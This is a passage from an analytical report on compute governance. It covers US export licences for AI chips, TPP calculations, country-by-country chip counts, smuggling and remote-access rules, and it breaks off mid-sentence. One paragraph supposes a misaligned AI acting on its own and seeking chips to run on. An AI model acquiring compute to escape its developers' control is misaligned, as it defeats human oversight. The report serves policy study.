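# Uneven global coverage of compute governance: where rules on AI chips and data centres apply, and what they miss

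## What it means for computing power to be governed

Compute governance is the use of law and policy on computing hardware to influence who can build and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems. "Compute" means computing power. The United States requires companies to get a licence before shipping the most powerful AI chips to certain countries. The European Union puts extra duties on developers whose models took very large amounts of computation to train. Some rules also require companies that rent out computing power to identify their customers. These measures apply to people in only some countries, although the chips, and the services that run on them, often cross borders. Judging how much of the world's AI computing power the rules reach requires deciding what counts as reaching it, what unit to measure it in, and whom the rules should stop.

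### AI chips and the demand for them

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. Training a model means repeatedly adjusting the billions of numbers inside it until its outputs improve. Running it, called inference, means using those numbers to compute an answer to a user's request. Both require enormous numbers of multiplications and additions, most of which can happen at the same time, and an accelerator does far more of them at once than an ordinary processor can. Nvidia's H100 is the standard example. Google's TPU, Amazon's Trainium and Huawei's Ascend do the same job. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), a primer from a research group that tracks the industry, the H100 cost about $34,000 at its release in 2022, a single AI chip draws around 1,000 watts at full load, and frontier projects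 (those building the most capable models) need tens to hundreds of thousands of chips.

Developers need so many chips because training with more computation has reliably produced more capable models. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim, Belfield and colleagues (2024) report that the computation used to train notable AI systems doubled roughly every six months, a 350-million-fold increase in 13 years. The computation a dollar buys doubled only every two to two and a half years. Better chips therefore explain a small part of the growth, and the rest came from developers spending more and linking more chips together.

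Running one copy of a model for a single user takes far fewer chips than training it. Barnett (2026) writes in *The Closing Window* that training a frontier model takes 10,000 or 100,000 chips, and that a cluster of only a few can then run it. Most AI chips are nevertheless used mainly for inference, because a popular service has to answer millions of people at once.

### Why chips appeal to regulators

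Sastry and colleagues made the general case for controlling AI through compute, and most later work starts from it. They compare compute with the other inputs to an AI model (data, algorithms and skilled people) and find four properties that only compute combines.

Large collections of chips are detectable. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling, and sits in a building that needs permits and a grid connection. Chips are also excludable, meaning that their holder can keep others from using them. Anyone who wants to run a computation must possess a chip or rent time on one, and whoever has the chip can disconnect the user. A published algorithm cannot be controlled this way. The US government tried to restrict the RSA encryption method in the 1970s and failed. Chips can also be counted, since they are produced in series and have published speeds, whereas nobody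 has a good measure of talent. Finally, few firms make them. TSMC in Taiwan fabricates nearly all leading-edge AI chips. It depends on lithography machines that only ASML in the Netherlands builds and, as Epoch AI notes, on high-bandwidth memory that comes mostly from three suppliers.

Sastry and colleagues argue that regulating only the harmful use of AI, as governments do with most products, may come too late, because copies of a finished model are easy to steal or share and can run on hardware too small-scale to detect. They point to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which regulates precursor chemicals as well as weapons.

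The argument works well for large training runs but weakens as the amount of hardware falls. Sastry and colleagues concede that compute governance will be less effective against small deployments, and that finding a data centre does not reveal which models run inside it. Barnett adds that better algorithms keep reducing the computation needed for a given level of capability, with estimates from threefold to sixtyfold a year. That range is so wide that no one should rely on a threshold set today for long. Finally, a chip can be excludable in principle even when no authority can exclude anyone in practice. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, observes that export controls presuppose, but do not provide, the ability to check who uses a chip after its sale, notice when it moves on through a third country, and prevent a barred party from renting it.

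### Coverage

Coverage is the share of AI computing power for which some authority can both learn who uses it and stop that use. These two conditions correspond fairly closely to the three capacities that Sastry and colleagues think compute can strengthen. Visibility means learning who uses the chips. Allocation (deciding who gets chips) can stop a use before it happens, and enforcement (acting against a violation) can stop it afterwards.

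Governing computing power usually begins with knowing where the chips are. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) treats location as a step that often has to come before any check on what chips are doing. Location alone is not enough, because an official may know a data centre's address and owner but not who rents the machines.

Rules often satisfy only one condition. US Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023 and a later order revoked in January 2025, required companies to report the existence, location and size of very large clusters. Such reports inform a government but do not give it the power to switch anything off. A government can prevent a delivery by refusing an export licence, but if it approves the delivery, it may learn nothing more about the users afterwards.

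Suppose a country has 100,000 H100s. Its authorities can identify the users of 75,000 of them and can cut off the users of 65,000. They can do both for 55,000, so coverage is 55%. An assessor who looked only at reporting duties would put it at 75%, and one who counted every chip subject to any rule would put it at 85% (75,000 plus 65,000, less the overlap of 55,000). Lists of laws by country make the second mistake the easier one to make.

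The word "can" also needs defining. A power may exist in statute but have no inspectors to enforce it. It may also work too slowly. Training a large model takes weeks, so an order that spends a year in court will not interrupt the training. It makes sense to count legal powers first, then discount them where evidence shows they are weaker in practice.

### Four points where law can take hold

A chip passes through several hands, and a government can act on any of them if it has jurisdiction there.

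The chip maker knows how many chips it has sold and who first bought them, but it knows less once they are resold. A government can order it to refuse a sale. The exporter is whoever sends the chips across a border, which may be the maker, a server assembler or a dealer. Governments control exports through licences, which can carry conditions about what happens later. The data-centre operator is best placed from day to day, because its billing records show who used which chips and for how long, and it can close an account in minutes. Ansari classes monitoring through such records as possible now but limited, since each operator sees only its own customers. The state where the building stands has the bluntest powers. It can send inspectors, cut the electricity or seize the machines, whether or not the operator cooperates.

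These four need not be in one country. Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator* relays a Wall Street Journal report that ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, planned to use 36,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips in a Malaysian data centre that a cloud company would run. Nvidia said the arrangement was legal under the US rules then in force. ByteDance would have remote access, meaning that it would use the chips over a network without importing or possessing them. Two invented details complete the example: a dealer in Singapore exported the servers, and the cloud company's legal home is the United Arab Emirates.

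| Point of hold | Country in the example | What the authorities there can learn | What they can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | United States (design), Taiwan (fabrication) | Numbers sold, first buyer | Further sales |
| Exporter | Singapore (invented) | Consignee, declared use | The shipment, before it leaves |
| Data-centre operator | United Arab Emirates (invented) | Customers, hours of use | A customer's access |
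| State where the building stands | Malaysia | Site, owner, power draw | Electricity, the premises themselves |

Five governments have some power over this cluster, and a sixth, China's, has authority over the customer, but the cluster could still be poorly covered. If the Emirates had no law requiring the operator to identify its customers, and Malaysia had no law letting officials act on that information, no government might be able to both find out who the customers are and act on it, whatever the paperwork in Singapore. The governments can combine their partial powers only if they share what they know.

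A country's rules on chips can also apply outside its borders. Greenberg Traurig's *Navigating GPU Export Controls and AI Use Restrictions in Data Center Operations* (2025), a law firm's guide, warns that an operator outside the United States breaks US law if it knowingly buys chips exported without the required licence. US authorities can therefore claim jurisdiction over a foreign operator because of how its chips were exported. It is less certain whether they can enforce the law against a company with no US assets.

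### Units of computing power

Counting chips one by one gives misleading totals, because they differ so much in speed. US export rules use a score called total processing performance (TPP). In Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the agency that administers the controls defines it as

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length.

MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions per second. The formula doubles this rate because each step contains two operations, though manufacturers' data sheets usually include the doubling already. Bit length is the number of binary digits in the numbers the chip multiplies. Multiplying by bit length puts faster, less precise arithmetic and slower, more precise arithmetic on a common scale. For example, 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and 300 trillion at 16 bits both give 4,800, the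 main threshold in the 2023 rule.

Nvidia's older A100 performs 312 trillion operations a second at 16 bits, so its TPP is 312 × 16, or about 4,990, just over that threshold. The H100 performs about 989 trillion, for a TPP of about 15,800. An A100 therefore has about 0.32 times the computing power of an H100, so a data centre with 30,000 A100s has the computing power of about 9,500 H100s.

That last figure is in H100-equivalents, the unit most researchers prefer for adding up stocks of different chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a public database, calculates it from peak speed at 8 bits instead of TPP. The two methods agree for most chips, since halving the bit length usually doubles the speed. Newer chips count as more than one H100. The B200 counts as a little over two, so the Malaysian cluster is something like 80,000 H100-equivalents rather than 36,000.

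Common mistakes with these numbers are using the wrong speed and the wrong threshold. Data sheets often advertise a speed for "sparse" calculations, in which the chip skips zeros, but the US rule expressly excludes it. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, describes the H100 as almost ten times over the US limits. That matches the lower limit of 1,600, which applies to chips that pack a lot of performance into a small area, but the H100 is only a little over three times the 4,800 limit.

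A deeper problem is that peak speed leaves out memory. The H200 has the same processing die as the H100 but more and faster memory, so it runs finished models better despite scoring about the same. The US government evidently took this into account when it relaxed its policy on some sales to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set a ceiling on memory bandwidth as well as on TPP. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing power measured by 8-bit speed grew 2.6-fold. H100-equivalents are therefore good enough for comparing countries, but a rougher guide to how many copies of a model a given stock of chips could run.

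### Whom the rules are meant to stop

The same coverage figure can be reassuring or alarming, depending on the regime's purpose. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) distinguishes several dangers, including war between great powers, misuse by malicious actors, and loss of control over AI systems. These suggest three possible aims for a compute regime: slowing a rival state, keeping chips from a particular firm or criminal group, or denying resources to a misaligned AI, meaning a system that pursues goals its developers did not intend, if it began to act on its own and sought chips to run on.

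Existing chip controls were mostly written to constrain a rival state. The Bureau of Industry and Security presented its 2023 rule as a restriction on China's ability to modernise its military, and its 2026 revision refers to maintaining American "technological superiority". The revision also requires the Chinese buyer to run know-your-customer (KYC) checks to prevent remote access by prohibited parties, but this requirement applies only when someone applies for one kind of licence.

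How much a control slows a rival state depends on how many chips leak relative to the number the state already has. If 50,000 chips leak to a state with millions, little changes. But 50,000 is within Barnett's range for training a frontier model, and far more than anyone needs to run one. A control that works tolerably well against a state may therefore fail against a much smaller actor.

The aim also determines whose authority counts. Suppose Chinese officials can identify and cut off the users of certain chips in Shanghai. Those chips are covered if the aim is to stop a criminal group or a runaway AI that China also wants to stop, but not if the aim is to slow China. An estimate of coverage is therefore hard to use unless it names the unauthorised actor, the party to be denied computing power.

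The assessment starts with a count of chips by country, then covers the reach of US export licences and the duties that fall on data centres. It then covers what these rules miss: large sites in lightly regulated countries, diverted chips, chips installed before the rules applied, and China's own production. These findings are the basis for comparing control at the factory with control at the data centre, and for judging whether the computing power outside these controls would be enough for each kind of actor.

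## Counting the world's AI chips by country

Estimating coverage requires counting the world's AI chips and dividing the total among countries. No public register lists the chips, so researchers work from company accounts, customs records and reports on individual data centres, which tie a chip to a country in different ways. Estimates published since 2025 put China's share at about 5%, 10%, 15% or 18%, and they differ mostly because they count different things.

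### The world total

Epoch AI estimates how many chips Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei have delivered, mainly from revenue, prices and analysts' reports. Its database leaves out smaller designers and does not subtract retired chips. Old chips make up little of the stock, however, because it has grown so fast. For most of the estimates, the top of the 90% confidence interval is about twice the bottom.

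By the end of 2025, the world's AI chips amounted to about 20 million H100-equivalents. This figure follows from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), which puts Google's holdings at around 5 million, or roughly a quarter of the world's total. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* also gives a total of about 20 million for chips sold from 2022 to 2025, and estimates that customers can rent about 9 million of them.

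Some articles still quote "more than 15 million" from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, which came out a few months earlier. One quarter's deliveries would explain most of the difference. The figures in Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* add up to about 4.5 million H100-equivalents for the last three months of 2025, including 2.96 million from Nvidia.

A year-old total is therefore badly out of date, but an assessor can project it forward. Josh You reports in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, which works out at about 26% a quarter. Starting from 4.5 million a quarter, the four quarters of 2026 would add roughly 5.7, 7.1, 9.0 and 11.3 million. The stock would reach 33 million in the middle of the year, about 50 million by early December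 and 53 million at the year's end.

Two other figures suggest that this may be low. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, reports that the total stock has grown an average of 3.3-fold a year since 2022, which would mean about 60 million H100-equivalents by early December. That average includes an unusual surge in 2023. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reports an Epoch AI count of more than 60 very large sites in July 2026, with about 12 million H100-equivalents, or 27% of the computing power deployed worldwide. Dividing 12 million by 0.27 gives a world total of 44 million, well above the 33 million from the first method. But some of the sites are still under construction, and if the 12 million includes unfinished capacity, the 44 million is unreliable. A working figure of 50 million for December 2026, with a range of 40 to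 65 million, seems reasonable. Most published national shares refer to earlier dates, so they should be multiplied by the world total for the same date.

### Chips by owner

Epoch AI's ownership data, published in April 2026, list AI chips by the company that holds them. Epoch AI starts with Nvidia's statements that its few largest customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue. It divides that half among those customers using analysts' estimates, then checks the result against what Microsoft and Meta say they spend on equipment. It assigns the chips that Google and Amazon design to those two companies, and all of Huawei's chips to Chinese customers.

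Epoch AI reports that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Chinese companies held just over 5% in total, less than any one of the largest American owners. A *New York Times* article quoted in the newsletter *Weekly* puts the Chinese holdings at roughly 1.16 million H100-equivalents, up from 244,000 at the start of 2024. Those holdings grew nearly fivefold in two years, but the Chinese share of the world total fell because others bought faster.

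Epoch AI uses "owner" loosely. It credits rented chips to the cloud company that rents them out, and ignores joint ventures and outside investors. The Chinese figure covers only official purchases. It excludes smuggled chips, which the database shows as an optional separate category, and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. The project did not try to determine where the chips are located.

The ownership data don't show how much computing power companies from most countries hold, including Emirati, Indian and French companies. Subtracting the five American companies and China leaves about 24% of the world's computing power, which is split between other American firms, such as the specialist AI cloud company CoreWeave, and owners in all other countries. This remainder also includes many of the projects that Nvidia calls "sovereign AI", which are purchases supported by governments outside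 the United States. Sovereign AI made up around 15% of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025, and companies rather than states appear to own most of the chips.

### Chips by location

The newest count by location, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* (October 2026), reports that 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. That leaves about 18% for all other countries combined. The count uses customs records, which can show where chips go because companies package almost all advanced AI chips in Taiwan, and adds an estimate of China's own production. The American share is rising. It was 78% in the first half of 2026, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the same study.

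Customs records can also mislead, because goods may be shipped on to another country and two countries' records of the same trade can disagree. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that in 2024–25 China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China. An analyst who relied on the Malaysian records would wrongly count $3.2 billion of servers as still in Malaysia.

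An older method lists individual clusters and records the location of each. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) found about 75% of the performance in its list in the United States and 15% in China. Epoch AI gives the same shares for May 2025, and people still quote them widely. But the list covered only an estimated 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer performance as of March 2025, because it depends on what owners disclose. For that reason, the Federal Reserve (2026) treats the data for China as a lower bound.

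China's true *share* could be below 15%, because the list misses most American chips too and may miss a larger proportion in one country than in the other. Suppose China had 8% of the world's computing power. If the researchers found Chinese clusters at twice the rate of others, their list would show about 15% in China (0.16 ÷ 1.08). If they found Chinese clusters at half the rate, it would show about 4%.

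Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, at Oxford, surveyed cloud regions, the groups of data centres from which a cloud company sells its services. They found regions with AI chips in about 33 countries. In 24 of these, the chips were suitable for training models, and in the other nine or so they were suited only to running them. The survey is useful for estimating how many governments would have to act for customer checks to cover every place where the surveyed companies rent out AI chips. It is much less useful for measuring how much computing power each government would reach, because it counts each country once, whether its regions are small or enormous. It also leaves out chips that companies keep for their own use, such as those of Meta, which is one of the five largest owners and has no cloud business.

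### Chips by operator

A government can also have authority over a data centre abroad because one of its companies runs it. Lawyers call this the nationality principle. The territorial principle instead gives authority to the state where the building stands. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, tried to measure how far authority based on nationality extends. They listed 775 data-centre projects in 123 countries outside the United States, using news articles, government announcements and industry reports up to the third quarter of 2024. For each project they recorded the operator's nationality and, where they could find it, the amount invested, which they used as a stand-in for computing power.

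American companies operated 18% of the projects, which made up 48% of the investment value. For projects with a reported AI use, the figures were 27% and 56%. Projects run by Chinese companies made up 5% of the total value, and those run by domestic operators 11%. The researchers could find no operator for the remaining 36%. Among projects with a known operator, American companies ran about three-quarters by value.

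Richardson and colleagues then estimated how much of the world's computing capacity the US government could claim authority over. They took an industry estimate that 54% of capacity stands in the United States and added the American-operated part of the rest:

0.54 + (0.46 × 0.48) = 0.76

The 76% result should be treated with caution because the 54% comes from a count of hyperscale data centres (the very large ones run by the biggest internet companies), and much of what they hold is not AI chips. The calculation also applies the 48% to all capacity outside the United States, including China's, although Richardson and colleagues acknowledge that public data on Chinese projects are scarce and that American operators are probably rarer there.

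The customs count allows a better estimate of the share of AI computing power over which the United States could make a legal claim. About 72% of computing power is in the United States, and another 18% is in countries other than China, where American companies operate 56% of it. The total is 0.72 + (0.18 × 0.56), or about 82%. It would be about 87% if American companies also operated every AI project without a known operator (25% of the value). Both figures are rough because they combine a chip count from 2026 with investment plans from 2024. They also measure possible legal claims, which are much weaker than coverage. Richardson and colleagues note that whether a claim leads to control depends on enforcement, the company's cooperation and agreements with the host country.

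The sample is also biased. The researchers began by asking an AI search tool whether each country had any "sovereign compute projects", which is more likely to turn up government-backed schemes than ordinary commercial data centres. The $360 billion of investment in the list includes projects not yet built.

### Chips by user

Counts of chips by user are the closest to what most regulators want to know, but they are also the rarest. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) covers five American AI developers. Its central estimates for the end of 2025 were 1.74 million H100-equivalents for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, 1 million for Meta's AI laboratory and 0.62 million for SpaceXAI. Together, the five used about 6.1 million, or 30% of the world's stock. The ranges are wide. Google DeepMind's runs from 1 to 2.5 million because Google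 does not disclose how it divides its chips between its own researchers and its cloud customers.

OpenAI owns very few of the 1.74 million chips it uses, so almost all of them appear in the ownership data under Microsoft, Oracle and other cloud companies. The user of these chips could be defined as OpenAI, which rents them, or as the around one billion people worldwide who send requests to the models running on them. For judging coverage, the user should normally be the party that rents the chips and decides what runs on them. The second definition may be needed when the concern is someone misusing a finished model.

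### Why China's share runs from 5% to 18%

| What is counted | Date | United States | China | Main omission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power by owner (Epoch AI) | End of 2025 | At least 71% | Just over 5% | Smuggled chips; chips rented abroad |
| Computing power by location, from customs data (Epoch AI) | 2022 to mid-2026 | 72% | About 10% | Chips that moved on unrecorded |
| Performance of known clusters by location (Pilz and colleagues) | March 2025 | 75% | 15% | 80–90% of world performance |
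| Number of chips (何) | Published October 2026 | Not given | About 18% | Differences in speed |
| Investment by operator, outside the US only (Richardson and colleagues) | Third quarter of 2024 | 48% | 5% | Operators of 36% of the value |

China's share is 18% when measured in chips but 10% when measured in computing power, which would make its average chip about half as fast as the average chip elsewhere. One explanation is export controls and China's reliance on slower chip models.

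Smuggling explains much of the difference between the 5% and 10% figures for China's share. China's official holdings of 1.16 million H100-equivalents are 5.8% of a world total of 20 million. Epoch AI's central estimate is that smugglers had brought in another 660,000 by the end of 2025. Nvidia sold those chips, so the world total already includes them. Adding them to China's holdings brings the country to 1.82 million, or 9.1%. With Epoch AI's low and high estimates of smuggling (290,000 and 1.6 million), China's share would be about 7% or 14%. The central result is close to the customs figure, but the two cover different periods and the match may be partly coincidence.

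Neither figure includes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, which usually belong to foreign cloud companies. These chips have to be added separately when estimating what Chinese developers can use, but should be left out when estimating what the Chinese government could seize.

### One cluster, three countries

The methods give different results for the earlier example of ByteDance's Malaysian cluster, which has about 80,000 H100-equivalents and a hypothetical Emirati operator, assumed here to own the chips as well.

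Counting by location assigns the 80,000 chips to Malaysia, counting by owner or operator assigns them to the Emirates, and counting by user assigns them to China. All three counts are correct, but adding the three national totals together would count the cluster three times. Epoch AI's dataset doesn't list Emirati companies, so it would put the chips under "Other" in a count by owner or operator.

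The choice hardly affects the world total, since 80,000 is 0.4% of the stock at the end of 2025, but including the cluster would raise the official holdings of Chinese companies by 7%. Counting a dozen similar contracts would nearly double those holdings.

Listing each cluster separately, with columns for its location, owner, operator and main user, is safer than starting from national totals. The assessor can then check whether rules cover each cluster, though even complete columns will not settle this. In *AI supply chain country report*, a survey of 47 countries and territories, Liu and Turobov (2026) distinguish activities that take place in a country from those of companies headquartered there, and warn that neither connection alone establishes government control.

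### Common errors and how to spot them

Counting announced sites as running ones produces the largest errors. A graphic on Voronoi, a site that publishes data graphics, lists the United Arab Emirates as having more than 23 million H100-equivalents, which is more than the entire world had at the end of 2025. The same graphic lists only 188,000 chips for the Emirates, so each chip would have to equal about 120 H100s. A B200 equals a little over two. For South Korea, the figure is about 250 H100s per chip. The most likely explanation is that the graphic includes planned sites in its computing power figures but not in its chip counts.

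Two quick checks are comparing the national figure with the world total for the same date and dividing H100-equivalents by the number of chips. The Federal Reserve avoids the problem by charting planned clusters separately from existing ones. Plans also slip. Richardson and colleagues found reports of delays, cancellations or other serious setbacks for 12% of the projects they studied, and for 30% of those in Malaysia.

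Estimates of chip numbers based on a site's power must allow for cooling, networking and other equipment, because the whole site draws roughly twice as much power as its chips do. If each chip draws 1,000 watts, as a modern AI chip does, a 100-megawatt site holds about 50,000 chips. Converting power to H100-equivalents also depends on when the chips were made, as newer chips do more work per watt. OpenAI's disclosed power and Epoch AI's estimates of its computing power imply about 515 H100-equivalents per megawatt at the end of 2023, 640 at the end of 2024 and 920 at the end of 2025. Using the 2023 ratio for a new site would understate its computing power by more than 40%. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* accounts for this by working out which chips Nvidia was selling when each block of power came into use, allowing several months for installation.

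Many data centres contain few or no AI chips, so no ratio of chips to megawatts will work for them. A national figure in megawatts is suspect unless its author says how much of the power serves AI chips.

The last common error is to treat a buyer's billing address as the chips' location. Singapore is the usual example. Companies have Nvidia's invoices sent there while the hardware goes elsewhere, so sales by billing address make Singapore look like a far larger host than it is. Even a delivery record may show only the first buyer, often a firm that assembles servers. Trade statistics can mislead in a similar way. OEC BotMarket's *AI Infrastructure Trade Flows* (2026) attributes 20.2% of the world's processor imports in 2023 to Hong Kong, 8.9% to Singapore and 4.9% to the United States. The customs category includes ordinary processors as well as AI chips, and much of what enters a trading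 hub soon leaves. A large share of sales or imports in a country with few known data centres able to house the chips is a sign of this error.

*WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 Nvidia H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, waiting for Beijing to allow large-scale imports. Their combined computing power is about half of what Chinese companies officially held at the end of 2025. Someone counting sales could already assign those chips to China, and someone counting imports could assign them to Hong Kong, although no one was using them.

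## How far United States export licences reach

The H200s in storage in Hong Kong needed a US export licence to get there, although TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan. US export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, and it applies to most advanced chips wherever they are made. Other sales of the same chip need no licence. Whether a sale needs one depends on five facts: what the item is, where it is going, where the buyer's ultimate parent company has its headquarters, what the chips will be used for, and what the seller knows. A sale that needs no licence on one ground may still need one on another, so an assessor has to check all five.

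A licence requirement allows the US government to block a sale but does not ban sales outright. The Bureau of Industry and Security reviews each application under a published policy. Under a "presumption of denial" it will normally refuse, while "case-by-case review" leaves the outcome open.

### The rules since 2022

In October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security first required licences to export advanced AI chips to China. The rule applied to chips that combined high speed with fast links to other chips, so Nvidia kept selling to China by designing versions with slower links, the A800 and H800. In October 2023, the Bureau dropped link speed from the definition. According to *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, 2023), the new rule kept the China-wide licence requirement and closed loopholes in it.

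The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, then extended the licence requirement to the whole world and sorted countries into tiers. Close allies such as Japan, Germany and Canada were to receive chips fairly freely, arms-embargoed countries almost none, and the countries in between limited quantities. The rule also controlled the export of some model weights, the numbers inside a trained model. Even in allied countries, according to a summary on JD Supra, some buyers had to certify that they would not pass chips on outside the favoured group, and renting them out over a network counted as passing them on. For shipments above 253,000,000 TPP, or about 16,000 H100s, the Bureau had to receive the certificate before the chips left.

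The Diffusion Rule was never applied in practice, including the three tiers of countries described in articles from 2025. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. The text remained in the regulations for another eighteen months, and *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes a period in which nobody was sure which parts still applied.

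Two changes in 2026 produced the present rules. In January the Bureau of Industry and Security relaxed its policy on selling H200-class chips to China. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, tightened the rules on data centres abroad that serve Chinese companies.

### The item

Every item under US export control has a classification number. Number 3A090 covers advanced chips, and 4A090 covers computers and assemblies that contain them. A chip falls into the most tightly controlled category, 3A090.a, if its TPP is at least 4,800. It also does so if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its performance density is at least 5.92, where

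performance density = TPP ÷ chip area in square millimetres.

The second criterion prevents makers from selling many small, fast chips in place of one large one. A chip with a TPP of 2,000 and an area of 300 square millimetres has a density of 6.7, so it falls into the category. A chip with the same TPP and an area of 400 square millimetres would have a density of 5.0 and fall into 3A090.b, which is less tightly controlled.

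A chip that stays under the limits can still need an export licence. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia by letter that it needed a licence to sell China the H20, which Nvidia had designed to fall below the limits. Such letters bind only the company that receives them, and an assessor who reads only the published rules will miss them.

The foreign direct product rule applies US export law to goods made abroad with US technology, so chips made outside the United States are mostly subject to the same rules. For advanced chips, it now applies whatever the destination. According to Morrison Foerster, the November rule kept this worldwide scope from the Diffusion Rule but removed most of that rule's other provisions. A Taiwanese server maker shipping to a Malaysian buyer therefore has to follow US export law, although neither company is American.

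Export law does not apply to chips that stay in the United States. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, the Bureau concluded in January 2009 that supplying computing power through the cloud fell outside its regulations, and confirmed this in 2014. A Chinese company could therefore rent chips that it could not legally buy. The November rule narrows this freedom for data centres abroad but does not change the Bureau's basic position. Renting H100s in Virginia to a company in Beijing still counts as a service rather than an export, unless some other restriction applies to the company.

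### The destination

Exports of covered chips require a licence if the destination is in Country Group D:1, D:4 or D:5. These US lists cover countries that raise concerns about national security (D:1) or missile technology (D:4), and countries under US arms embargoes (D:5). China appears in D:5, while Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates appear in D:4. Exports to Macau, which US export law treats separately from the rest of China, also require a licence.

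The same has applied to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil since 19 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security chose these five because of their higher risk of diversion, in which chips are passed on to buyers the seller did not declare. The Secretary of Commerce can add countries after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. The Bureau threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions or new licence requirements.

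However, exporters do not need a licence to send chips to these five countries if the recipient company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States, provided that they report the transaction. If American companies' share of AI data-centre investment in these countries is close to the 56% that Richardson and colleagues found outside the United States as a whole, more than half of that investment is exempt from the destination requirement. The US government will at least learn from the reports where those chips went, which it would not otherwise know when a sale needs no licence.

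For China itself, licensing now depends heavily on the chip. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security moved one class of chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The class covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second that were on commercial sale in the United States by 13 January 2026, according to Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *BIS Paves the Way for Chip Exports to China* (2026). The H200, with a TPP of about 15,800 and bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes a second, is well within both limits. AMD's MI325X, at about 20,900 and 6,000, only just qualifies. The Bureau names both chips in *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026). The B200, at about 36,000 and 8,000, exceeds both limits.

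Applicants must meet several other conditions. According to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, the combined TPP of the exports may not exceed half of what customers in the United States have received for use there. A maker that had shipped a million H200s to American customers could send at most 500,000 to China. An independent laboratory must also check every shipment before it leaves the United States, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security, and the applicant must list any remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other countries.

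The United States may now approve H200 sales to China, but probably not B200 sales. Licence applications also identify the buyer and some of its customers. But they describe them only at the time of the application, and American officials cannot readily inspect the buyer's site in China.

### The headquarters of the ultimate parent

A Chinese company can buy chips through a subsidiary in another country, such as Ireland. Whether a sale needs a US licence can therefore depend on where the buyer's ultimate parent, the company at the top of the chain of ownership, has its headquarters. If that is in Macau or a Group D:5 country, the sale needs a licence wherever the chips are going. The Bureau issued guidance on the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies on 31 May 2026, and the November rule describes the licence requirement as already in force.

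This licence requirement depends on a company's headquarters rather than its ownership. If Chinese investors held 60% of a company founded and run in Singapore, and none of them was its parent company, it would probably fall outside the requirement because its headquarters are in Singapore. Under the November rule, chip exporters and data centres should still investigate direct and indirect ownership or control by persons in Group D:5 countries or Macau. Such ownership is a reason to check who really runs the company.

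The assessor should also check the Entity List, which names companies that need a licence for a wide range of American goods. In September 2025 the Bureau extended this requirement to companies at least half owned by those on the list, but it then suspended the extension for a year (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). The suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026 unless the Bureau prolonged it, so the assessor needs to check the status of a listed company's subsidiary at the date of each sale.

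### The end use

An end-use control requires a licence because of what an item will be used for, rather than where it will go. The November rule creates one for remote access, in a new § 744.24 of the export regulations. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre that gives companies from Group D:5 countries or Macau access to a significant volume of computing power. A company counts if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in one of those places. The data centre can be in any foreign country.

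The new control matters because it applies to data centres outside arms-embargoed nations, such as one in Norway with a large Chinese customer. Sales to data centres in arms-embargoed nations already needed a licence. Press accounts have confused the two: *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) summarises the rule as restricting the sales that were already covered. The dates given for the rule also vary. The Bureau's press release is dated 15 November, the Bureau filed the rule for public inspection on the 16th, and it took effect on the 19th.

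Both law firms give the threshold for a significant volume as more than 12,000,000 TPP in total. Dividing by the TPP of one chip converts this into a number of chips. For the H100,

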